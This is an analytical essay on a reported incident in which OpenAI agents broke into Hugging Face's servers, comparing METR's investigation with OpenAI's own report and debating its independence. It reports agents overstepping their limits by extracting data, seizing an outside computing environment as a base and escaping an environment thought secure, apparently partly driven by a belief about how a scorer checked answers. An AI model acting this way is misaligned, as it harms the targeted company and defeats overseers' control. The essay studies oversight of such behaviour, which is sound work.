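Hugging Face's logs are especially valuable because OpenAI neither chose nor held them. The investigators relied on timelines from both companies for some technical details of the break-in, and concentrated on the agents' behaviour and reasoning. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach (2026) reports 17,600 agent actions, a count that appears to come from Hugging Face's side. It can't be compared with the 70,000 messages and files, because an agent could send many messages without accessing Hugging Face, or take many actions there without posting about them.

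A better comparison would match individual events in Hugging Face's logs to the transcripts. If Hugging Face recorded an intrusion that appears in no transcript, the transcripts must be missing an agent or part of a run. This would reveal gaps that the check on 100 messages could not. The logs might also be flawed, since the agents had reached deep into Hugging Face's systems.

Published dates for the break-in differ. Fortune says the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, but according to the investigators' reconstruction, they first extracted data from a server on 11 July. The accounts may refer to different events. On 9 July, agents began focusing on a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and gained control of an outside computing environment, which they later used as a base for the attack.

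OpenAI published its own report on the same day as the investigators. According to Fortune, it is 37 pages long, less than half the length of theirs. It covers subjects the investigators could not, including why existing safeguards failed and how OpenAI plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI says outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its understanding. But *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* points out that the report includes essentially none of the agents' reasoning in their own words, so readers have to accept OpenAI's description of it.

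The two reports agree that an internal research model was mainly responsible. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators used OpenAI's data. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the safeguards and repairs, along with whatever its advisers confirmed in private.

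### The dispute over independence

Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that the terms made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared it to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage is already gone and investigators have only days to read the evidence, and said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited the scope of an investigation in this way (Fortune, 2026).

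The comparison is strongest on scope. Air accident investigators usually have legal powers to collect evidence, and the manufacturer cannot tell them to leave out the design of the aircraft. OpenAI excluded the model's training and the company's safeguards, which are the nearest equivalents. It also excluded the question of whether there was a wider pattern. That question became more pressing in September, when Fortune reported on another episode, involving OpenAI agents, a message board and a German wiki, which the company had apparently decided not to disclose.

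OpenAI had partly addressed the complaint about time by the time the report came out. It had tripled the planned number of days and increased tenfold the amount of text the investigators could process per minute. Even so, the investigators had to leave whole analyses unread because they had only six days.

OpenAI's influence over the wording is harder to assess. The investigators admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that METR's work depends on good relationships with developers. These considerations affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive claims. They praise OpenAI's openness and call the exercise an "excellent precedent".

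Critics can fairly call this a conflict of interest, but the admission is unusually frank. Readers who know about the pressure can give less weight to the report's praise of OpenAI and more to its measurements. The report also includes much that OpenAI might have preferred to leave out, such as the finding that the first selection of transcripts covered less than a third of the activity.

Wildeford is therefore largely right about the incident as a whole, because nobody independent has publicly examined its causes or OpenAI's response. His objection is less convincing when applied to what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. The investigators measured how complete their evidence for that period was and published the method and its weaknesses, which they could not have done if they had refused the terms.

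### The access METR asked for

METR had described a more ambitious investigation in a post on 28 July, the day before it accepted OpenAI's terms. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would try to determine what "motives" lay behind the behaviour and how they arose from training and deployment. Independent researchers would ideally lead the investigation, or at least review it. They would need to run the models involved and see relevant training data.

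| What METR wanted | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Independent researchers lead or review the investigation | They led a separate inquiry into seven questions, but did not review OpenAI's |
| Run the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, which was about 5% of the agents in the attack |
| See relevant training data | No; the causes in training were out of scope |
| Establish whether the behaviour is part of a pattern | Out of scope |
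| Test whether the agents would do something worse | Out of scope |

Investigators would have benefited most from being able to run the main model. They could have restarted an agent from the point just before it joined the attack and changed one condition at a time, such as telling it that the scorer checks only the final answer, giving it a task it could solve, or giving it an easy way to report the problem to a person. Suppose 60 of 100 restarted agents joined the attack under the original conditions. If only five joined once they knew how the scorer worked, the mistaken belief about the scorer would explain most of the behaviour. If 55 still joined, OpenAI would have to look for the cause elsewhere, probably in training.

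OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to a model that had just helped break into another company, but investigators could test it without returning it to ordinary use. They could run it on isolated computers with a simulated copy of Hugging Face, under closer supervision than in July. The test would carry some risk, since the agents had already escaped one environment that OpenAI believed was secure. Sharing training data would be safer, although OpenAI would probably regard it as a trade secret.
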